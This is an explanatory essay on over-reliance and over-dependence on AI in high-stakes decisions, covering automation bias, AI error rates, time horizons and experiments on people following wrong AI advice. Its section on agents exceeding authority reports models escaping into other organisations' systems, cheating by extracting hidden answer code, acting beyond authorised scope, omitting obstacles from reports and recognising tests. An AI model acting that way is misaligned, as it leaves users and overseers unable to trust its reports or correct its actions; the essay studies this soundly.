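# Over-dependence on AI in high-stakes decisions: whether it endangers present and future generations

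## The argument and the words it uses

People or institutions are over-dependent on AI when they can no longer do important work without an automated system and the system's failure would cause serious harm. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks to decide who gets a loan, and armies to pick out targets. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began worrying about how automation affects its users long before such software existed. That worry has grown into a policy argument that systems as imperfect as today's should stay out of some critical decisions, to protect present and future generations.

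1. Current AI systems make errors in high-stakes decisions, and these errors are hard to foresee or notice.
2. People who use such a system check it less as time goes on, and they lose the ability to do without it.
3. Under certain conditions this makes a setting more dangerous than it was.
4. Some of the lost abilities are hard to rebuild, so later generations inherit the danger.
5. People now have a duty not to impose that danger.
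6. Limiting the use of AI would prevent more harm than it would cause.

*Conclusion:* people should limit the use of AI in high-stakes decisions wherever the conditions in premise 3 hold.

The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2, because an AI system does little damage if it is almost never wrong or if somebody catches all its unforeseen errors. Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, which experiments or accident records can support or undermine. Premise 5 is a moral claim. Premise 6 is a comparison, so it needs a baseline of what would happen without the AI system. For example, tired radiologists also miss tumours, so a rule that hands all the scans back to them could lead to deaths.

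Someone who rejects premise 4 can still accept the conclusion for the sake of people alive today, but rejecting premise 6 leaves no reason to accept it, however alarming the other five premises may be. The phrase "under certain conditions" in premise 3 is also important, because without it the argument would count against lifts and spectacles.

### Hazard, reliance and dependence

A high-stakes setting is one in which a wrong decision can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or harm to many people at once. The term describes the setting rather than the software, because the same chatbot may be used to draft a birthday invitation and to summarise a patient's allergies.

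A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, as distinct from the harm itself and its probability. A locked fire exit is a hazard even when there is no fire. So a hospital can't refute premise 3 by pointing to five years without an accident. But almost anything can lead to harm somehow, so calling an arrangement hazardous isn't very informative until someone explains how the harm would come about and roughly how likely it is.

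Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy in that kind of case warrants. Automation bias and complacency both contribute to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked.

Dependence means being unable to do a task acceptably without the system. People can become dependent through deskilling, which is losing a skill through disuse, or through never-skilling, which is not acquiring a skill because a system did the work during their training. Institutions can become dependent more quickly. A hospital that dismisses its night-shift radiologists depends on its scan-reading software from that evening on, even if every one of those radiologists can still read a scan.

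Over-dependence is dependence on a system whose failure would cause serious harm and for which no adequate fallback exists. A fallback is whatever can take over when the system fails, such as people, skills or procedures. The definition therefore depends on what counts as adequate. A binder of paper forms that nobody has opened since 2015 is a fallback but is unlikely to be adequate. Borrowing staff from the next town might be enough for one hospital but may not work in a correlated failure, when many users fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a system.

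### Four examples

Definitions like these are easy to nod through, so it helps to try them on cases where most people already have an opinion.

Many adults could not quickly divide 4,187 by 23 on paper, so they depend on a pocket calculator. They don't over-rely on it, because a working calculator gets division right, and that accuracy justifies accepting every answer. They aren't over-dependent either. Even a nurse working out a drug dose isn't, because when a calculator breaks, the screen usually goes blank, so she notices and can use the one in her phone.

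A pacemaker is a harder case for the definition. Some people who wear one have almost no heartbeat of their own. If the device stops while such a patient is far from a hospital, nobody can take over in time. Doctors check the battery and replace the device on schedule, which makes failure rare but doesn't give the patient a fallback. By the definition this patient is over-dependent, but nobody would propose removing the pacemaker, because without it the heart would beat too slowly or stop. Calling the patient over-dependent therefore identifies a danger but doesn't settle what to do about it, which requires the weighing in premise 6. The patient's inability also came from heart disease, whereas premise 2 concerns abilities that people lose (or never gain) because a system does the work for them.

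Suppose a driver follows her satellite navigation past a warning sign and onto a flooded road. She over-relies on it, but if she grew up in the town and knows three other ways home, she isn't dependent on it. Her passenger, a visitor, could never find the hotel without the device but would have stopped at the sign. He is dependent but does not over-rely. Since either condition can occur without the other, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, training the driver to heed warning signs would not help the visitor find the hotel without the device.

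Most drivers would only arrive late if their navigation device failed, so they aren't over-dependent on it. An ambulance crew in an unfamiliar district could be, if the service has thrown out its maps and the dispatchers use the same software.

The last case is a doctor who accepts every AI reading of a scan. Whether this is over-reliance depends on how accurate the AI and the doctor each are. Suppose, with invented figures, that she handles 1,000 scans. The AI is right on 98 percent of the 900 ordinary scans but only 60 percent of the 100 from an old scanner. Working alone, the doctor is right on 90 percent of each kind.

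| What the doctor does | Ordinary scans right (of 900) | Old-scanner scans right (of 100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything herself | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Accepts every AI reading | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Accepts the ordinary ones, reads the old-scanner ones herself | 882 | 90 | 972 |

She gets 30 fewer readings right by accepting everything than she would with the best policy, so she over-relies on the system. She still gets 42 more right than she would without it. Over-reliance and a real improvement on the baseline can occur in the same clinic, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

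If the doctor can't tell which scans the AI handles badly, her best policy may be to accept every reading. (This leaves aside the chance that two independent readings together would catch more than either alone.) By the definition, she is then not over-relying, though the same 40 patients get a wrong result. The more strictly one takes premise 1, that the errors are hard to foresee, the less sense it makes to blame the person using the system, and the more the question shifts to whoever decided to install it.

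We can't tell from this whether she depends on the AI. A radiologist with thirty years' practice who accepts all its results because she is behind on her list could go back to reading scans without it tomorrow. A junior colleague who trained with the software couldn't read scans without it, even if they carefully send every image from an old scanner to a senior.

### From advice to automatic action

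AI systems take part in decisions to very different degrees. For example, software that monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could display a risk score and leave the nurse to decide what to do. It could also recommend an antibiotic and have a doctor sign the order. With more autonomy, it could place the order itself unless a doctor cancels it within ten minutes. With the most autonomy, it could start the drip, and no one would look at the decision until somebody reviewed the chart. Each step weakens human oversight, an arrangement in which a person monitors a system and can correct, override or stop it.

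Over-reliance takes a different form when a system moves from giving advice to acting automatically. With advice, a person accepts or rejects each output, and an observer could count how often. With automatic action, no one approves each case. The hospital's managers made a single decision to rely on the system when they switched it on, so any over-reliance was theirs. The official setting doesn't always match how the system is used. A doctor who signs every recommendation within two seconds is in effect letting the system act automatically.

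Some writers use "autonomy" for a different scale. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) adopts three levels from Zeigler (1990). A system at level 1 achieves objectives that someone has set, one at level 2 can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. This scale describes who chooses the goals, which has little to do with dependence. A pacemaker, for example, chooses no goals, but it acts on the patient's heart without anyone approving each decision first.

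### Where the argument comes from

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, set out the core of the argument in a 1983 paper called "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and stepping in takes skills that the operator no longer practises because the machine does the daily work. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than their predecessors, although the appeal of automation had been that they would need less.

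Her paper also contains an early form of premise 4. She observed that former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, so the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She meant generations of plant staff, a few decades at most. Extending her point to people not yet born is a large step, and later writers have to justify it themselves. Bainbridge also did not conclude that plants should automate less, so her work does not include premise 6.

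In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance on it. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when staff silence an alarm after too many false alarms and then miss a real emergency. "Abuse" is when managers and designers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people still doing it.

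Disuse complicates the case for limits on AI. People can die from trusting a machine too little, and a rule against using a machine imposes disuse whenever the machine would have done better. Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, but in AI policy the word now mostly means deliberate harm, such as fraud or weapons-making, so "over-reliance" is the safer term.

### Who makes the argument now

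Current writers mostly defend parts of the argument. The most official source is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts helped to produce it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its chapter on risks covers the unreliability of AI systems in one section and their effect on users' judgment in another, under "risks to human autonomy". The second section cites experiments in which people left an AI's mistakes uncorrected, and a clinical study in which doctors became worse at unaided detection. It also mentions researchers who fear that weakened skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that institutions could become less accountable over time. This concern is close to premise 3, but Bengio and colleagues call such wide effects "highly speculative".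 The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not go nearly as far as premises 5 and 6.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into 24 categories, two of which bear on the argument. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who trust AI systems or treat them as human, and who come to depend on them emotionally or materially. It includes harm from using AI in critical situations such as a medical emergency. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled". These categories don't fit the argument well. The first would include both a lonely teenager attached to a chatbot and a paramedic who trusts an AI's faulty diagnosis, while the paramedic's fading skills would go in the second. Neither description mentions a missing fallback, which separates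 over-dependence from ordinary dependence.

Some specialists rank over-reliance on AI among the technology's most serious risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites an earlier overview that lists it as one of three broad pathways to catastrophe, along with misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) and a single point of failure.

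A larger panel ranked it much lower on one measure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the Repository's categories. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity for the years 2025 to 2030, from negligible harm to catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion). Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 on this measure, but 8th when all the experts picked up to three risks that worried them most.

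Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Risks outside one's own field may be more vivid, or the experts may have had concerns that the severity scale does not capture. The second explanation fits some of the written comments. One expert described over-reliance as a slow erosion of judgment that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. This is roughly what premises 2 and 4 claim, and such a harm would barely register on a five-year scale. Another expert thought the panel was underrating the danger, because generative AI is so close to accurate that users stop being suspicious and then miss the big errors. The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to this risk, with a median of 4 out of 5.

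On average the panel gave every one of the 24 risks, including over-reliance, at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The over-reliance category also covers more than high-stakes decisions, since it includes a lonely teenager's reliance on AI. Both the category's 20th place, which counts against the argument about high-stakes decisions, and the 5 percent figure, which counts for it, are therefore weak evidence.

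Adewumi and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden come closest to arguing for a limit. They list "blind trust" among twelve reasons why AI must not be fully autonomous, by which they mean free to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They write that users increasingly accept AI decisions without critical evaluation. Most of their evidence concerns students who think less for themselves and young consumers who follow AI recommendations without checking them, though they also mention cases of teenage suicide. These users are very different from those in an intensive care unit or a courtroom, who are professionals and answer for their mistakes.

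As a remedy, Adewumi and colleagues want a responsible human to check what the AI does, and they leave it to developers and other stakeholders to decide how. One reason to want this oversight is that people may come to accept AI decisions without thinking. But if they do, the human doing the checking is likely to do the same, which is a reason to doubt that the oversight will work.

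## How current AI systems fail

How much a weak human check matters depends on the errors it has to catch, and according to premise 1, those errors are hard to foresee or notice. The word "imperfect", often applied to AI, covers four different properties: how often a system errs, how severe its worst errors are, whether users can notice them, and whether the system fails on cases unlike its training data. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but everyone finds out by the next day and few people come to harm. A dosing program that gives one patient in ten thousand ten times the right dose is wrong far less often, but it is far more dangerous because the error is severe and nothing on the screen looks odd.

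### Four kinds of imperfection

Frequency is the easiest of the four to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and published its results on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to the company's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once. So an analyst who gets the right figure can't assume that a colleague who asks the same question will get it too.

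Counting errors is a poor way to measure their severity. A wrong answer in a medical exam loses the same mark whether acting on it would give a patient a rash or kill her. Leading models now pass such exams, yet Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. That figure excludes harmless mistakes, but "potentially harmful" is still a broad category. Some newer tests penalise serious errors more heavily. On one legal benchmark that IBTimes UK describes, a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for the whole piece of work to zero.

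Whether users can notice an error depends partly on what the system tells them. OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-6.2 (the safety document published with a new model) that Astra and its lighter version, Sol, were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Suppose an assistant can't open one of a patient's three test results and writes its summary from the other two. A doctor who knew about the gap would look up the missing result, but she has no reason to check if the summary reads well and doesn't mention it.

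A model's stated confidence may not show whether its answer is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that language models mostly stated a confidence of 80 to 100 percent whether or not they were right. Those models are now old, but one proposed cause isn't specific to older models. In a 2025 paper covered by the same review, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training and testing models reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. If a test gives no marks for "I don't know", a model that guesses will score higher because some of its guesses will be right.

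The last property concerns unfamiliar cases, which researchers call "out of distribution". For example, a classifier may mislabel an image because the background lighting has changed. Margondai and colleagues describe a less obvious case from 2025, in which Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right far more often for projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the benchmark's projects. Their scores therefore overstated how well they would do on a company's private code. A hospital has the same problem if a vendor tests its software on scans that resemble the training scans. The hospital can try the software on its own patients first, but a rare disease may not turn up during the trial.

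Premise 1 depends more on whether users can notice a system's errors, and whether the errors occur in unfamiliar cases, than on how often they occur. If a system often makes obvious errors on a known kind of case, its users can send those cases elsewhere, as the doctor did with the scans from the old scanner.

### Reliability in high-stakes use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) concludes that no combination of existing methods ensures the reliability that critical domains require. Developers can make failures rarer by training a model on difficult inputs, connecting it to a database of facts, or testing it in a closed environment before release. But they often can't explain a model's behaviour, anticipate how it will fail, or show that a given failure won't happen. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

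The report has two limits. It came out in February 2026, and companies have released several generations of models since. Even then, Bengio and colleagues noted that many kinds of failure had become less likely. The report also covers only general-purpose AI, so we can't use it to judge the reliability of a program that only reads mammograms.

### What a 16-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

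*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. This is the task length at which the model fails half the time, so it doesn't mean the model can reliably do two days of work without supervision. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about 3 hours 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Most people wouldn't let a pharmacist who got one prescription in five wrong keep working, so it would be useful to know the horizon at 99 percent.

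Nobody has measured the task length at which the success rate is 99 percent, but we can estimate it from the two known points, 50 percent at 16 hours (960 minutes) and 80 percent at 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes). If, as METR does, we assume that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, then each time the task gets shorter by a given factor, the odds of success rise by a fixed factor. Going from 960 minutes to 186 makes the task 5.16 times shorter and raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99:1, and 99 is about 4 to the power of 3.31. The task must therefore be shorter than 960 minutes by a factor of 5.16 to the power of 3.31, or about 230, which makes it about 4 minutes long.

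| Success rate | Task length (in human time) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 16 hours | METR |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 90% | about 1 hour 11 minutes | arithmetic |
| 95% | about 29 minutes | arithmetic |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | arithmetic |

The last three rows depend on the first two, and the first is uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. Even the 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). If the true 50 percent figure for Mythos Preview were 24 hours and the 80 percent figure stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99 percent point would fall below 2 minutes. Technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*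 gives the 80 percent figure as 4 hours, which would raise the 99 percent point to about 10 minutes.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain, so the 99 percent point could be anywhere from under 2 minutes to about a quarter of an hour. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If so, shortening a task from half an hour to 4 minutes gains little reliability, and the 99 percent point may be below 2 minutes. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis in which Toby Ord found that the data fit exponential decay, meaning that the chance of failing is the same in every minute of the task. If an AI succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, this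 model puts the 99 percent point at about 14 minutes.

All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Naam estimates from company data that models reach 80 percent success on real work only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because an expert in the field can finish a task much faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses. A short task is also not necessarily a safe one to give an AI. A radiologist may need only 4 minutes to read a scan, but we can't infer from METR's software tasks how often an AI would misread it.

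### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder partly because more steps can go wrong. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, is arranging a patient's discharge. It has to read the notes, compare the drug lists, order the prescriptions, book the follow-up and write to the family doctor. If this takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes (0.99 to the power of 100). To complete 99 percent of discharges without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.99 percent of the time.

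The steps of a real task aren't independent, and AI systems can do better on long tasks than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If failures occurred independently at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46 percent would drop to about 21 percent. The drop was likely smaller in part because some tasks suit the agents and others don't, so failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task. The same data support this explanation, since the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

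When an AI system's errors cluster in certain kinds of task, someone who knows which kinds can keep those tasks for people. This weakens the claim that errors are hard to foresee, at least for organisations that collect data on where they occur. Agents can also do better than one would expect from their error rate at each step if something catches mistakes along the way, as when a pharmacy's computer rejects an impossible dose. But an agent that misses its own early mistake may build on it, and Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. When several agents work together, one agent's error can also spread to the others.

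### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent can complete a task and still do something that nobody authorised. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which models under test got into other organisations' systems online. In milder cases a model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, so anyone who checked only the result would have counted it as a success.

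In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately tell users what it had done. This is also a failure of noticeability, because users can't correct an action they never hear about.

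The decision is evidence that a developer's tests can catch such behaviour before the public uses a model. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it omits obstacles more often and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so the similar test results are less reassuring.

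### Will rapid progress make the premise obsolete?

A reader could accept all this and still expect it to be out of date in a year or two, because recent gains have been very large. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar puzzle environments, so it bears directly on how they handle new kinds of problem. When the test was released in March, the best model scored about half a percent (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software and 99.9 percent with software that rival developers can't use (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). It also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

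Error rates are falling too. On OpenAI's internal test of prompts that tend to induce errors, the error rate of its mid-range Terra model fell from 53.6 percent to 16.7 percent between versions at the lowest-effort setting reported, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). At maximum effort, the new version's error rate was 4.3 percent.

AI progress may also be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones describes the study in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the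 evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

The objection is largely right about how often AI systems fail. They will probably make fewer errors on most tasks a year from now, and a rule based on today's error rates would soon need revising. The objection is weaker for rare, severe errors, partly because ordinary tests are too small to detect them. Suppose a future model solved all 228 tasks in the set that Fithian analysed. We could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate on similar tasks was below about 1.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it erred less than once in 10,000 tasks would take roughly 30,000 tasks in a row without a mistake. We should expect the dosing program that is wrong for one patient in 10,000 to get a perfect score on a few hundred cases.

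The gains have also been greatest where a computer can check the answer, since developers can then train a model by rewarding its correct answers. METR's latest update, from November, includes tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Many high-stakes decisions are also hard to check. If a parole board keeps a man in prison on an AI's advice, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended after release.

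Newer models aren't better in every respect. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Within a month, the company had shelved the next version for failing to stay within its authority. A hospital that approved one version because of its test results would have to repeat the tests on the next. Its staff might also be less alert by then, because people tend to check a system less as it gets better.

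## Why people stop checking automated advice

Premise 2 begins with the claim that people check a system less over time. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, first with cockpit automation and more recently with chatbots. They have found that many people accept wrong advice they could have rejected, but also that some professionals ignore a machine that performs better than they do.

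### What goes wrong when people watch a machine

Automation bias includes two kinds of error. Suppose a pharmacist uses a program that recommends doses and warns him about dangerous combinations of drugs. If it recommends a dose that is plainly too high for the child's weight on the chart and he dispenses it, psychologists call this an error of commission, because he acted on bad advice. He makes an error of omission if the program gives no warning about two drugs that he knows are dangerous together and he fails to catch the problem himself.

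Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65 percent followed it.

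Complacency is harder to measure because the pharmacist can stop opening the charts and still cause no harm on most days. Researchers therefore have to find out whether he looks at the charts, not just count his mistakes.

A person who watches an automated system constantly can also lose track of what is happening. Mica Endsley, an engineer, defined situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An anaesthetist who adjusts the drugs by hand knows that her patient's blood pressure has been drifting down for twenty minutes, because she has been correcting it. If a machine makes the corrections, the pressure looks normal until the machine reaches its limit. Even if her skills are as good as ever, she then responds late, because she has to work out what has been going on while the patient gets worse.

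Even someone who sees a problem in time may wait for the machine to deal with it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which some drivers let a semi-autonomous car hit an object on the road. Trent Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, reported that 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, after half an hour of reliable automated driving on a test track. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and that they were responsible for supervising it.

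### How a good record reduces checking

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. They gave 24 volunteers three jobs at once in a flight simulation: keeping the aircraft on target, managing the fuel, and watching an automated system meant to detect and correct engine faults. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers in the variable group caught 82 percent of the faults the automation missed, while those in the constant group caught 33 percent.

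It made no clear difference whether the constant level of reliability was high or low, so consistency seems to have mattered more than the level itself. (Bailey and Scerbo, who tested more reliable automation in 2007, found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose.) The effect disappeared in a second experiment, where volunteers only had to watch the engine gauges. People with three jobs apparently shifted their attention to the two that always needed it, which is reasonable and is what a busy nurse would do too.

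It helps to look at the decision from the checker's side. Checking takes time whether or not there is an error to find. The pharmacist can estimate the chance of an error from the program's record, for example with Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* correct outputs and no errors, this rule puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2). If a check takes two minutes and always catches an error, the price of catching one rises quickly:

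| Correct outputs so far | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 24 minutes |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | about 3.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | about 33 hours |

Thirty-three hours of checking is worthwhile if it catches an error that would kill a child. But the pharmacist has a queue at the counter, and each check takes up his time while almost none find an error, so he starts to skip some.

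When a reviewer starts checking fewer of a program's prescriptions, he has less evidence of how accurate it is. If he checks one in ten, he finds about a tenth of the errors, and the rest look correct to him unless a patient comes back. The program then seems to be improving because he finds fewer errors, even though he is only checking less often.

People who check automated advice are most likely to miss rare failures, partly because people are bad at spotting what they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target, much as an airport screener searches bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

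Laplace's rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. A program's thousand correct doses for adults are weak evidence that its first dose for a premature baby will be right, but they have all raised the pharmacist's confidence. He has never seen the program get a baby's dose wrong, so he doesn't know what to look for.

### Lay people given wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could freely consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting answer to others,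 with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

The 80 percent figure can overstate the harm done by wrong advice. People working alone solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have given a wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points, to 31.5 percent, and participants had consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of those puzzles. If they answered the rest as they would have without a chatbot, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 divided by 0.528).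 This is a large effect, but about a third of what the 80 percent figure suggests.

When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71 percent. Across both kinds of puzzle, people whose chatbot was wrong about half the time averaged 51 percent, slightly better than people without one. They were also more confident (77 percent compared with 65), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

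Nobody had told these participants that the chatbot was rigged, and a person who has used ChatGPT before has some reason to trust it with a short puzzle. Their trust is harder to defend in the third experiment, where some of the 450 participants learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. Together, the payments and feedback made people more careful. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group, but still accepted it more than half the time.

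The incentives also made people better at solving puzzles alone. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2 percent of the paid group were right, compared with 45.5 percent when the chatbot gave wrong advice. The gap was about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the control group. One puzzle per person gives only a rough baseline, but there is no sign here that the incentives reduced the damage from wrong advice.

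Wrong advice may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that participants working alone got 27.5 percent of the answers right, while those with access to an AI got 9.2 percent. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and people with it declined only 3 percent. When money was at stake, people with the AI declined 8 percent instead of 3, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

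Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so we can't use the fall in accuracy to judge AI in ordinary use. Other researchers have also not yet reviewed the paper. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for high-stakes decisions. A junior doctor who says she doesn't know will usually ask a senior colleague, but if an AI has given her an answer, she may not ask anyone.

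### Doctors given wrong advice

Studies that use film trivia and puzzles don't show whether training protects people from following bad advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The researchers suggested a category for each image, on the standard scale from harmless to almost certainly cancer, and told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

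| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

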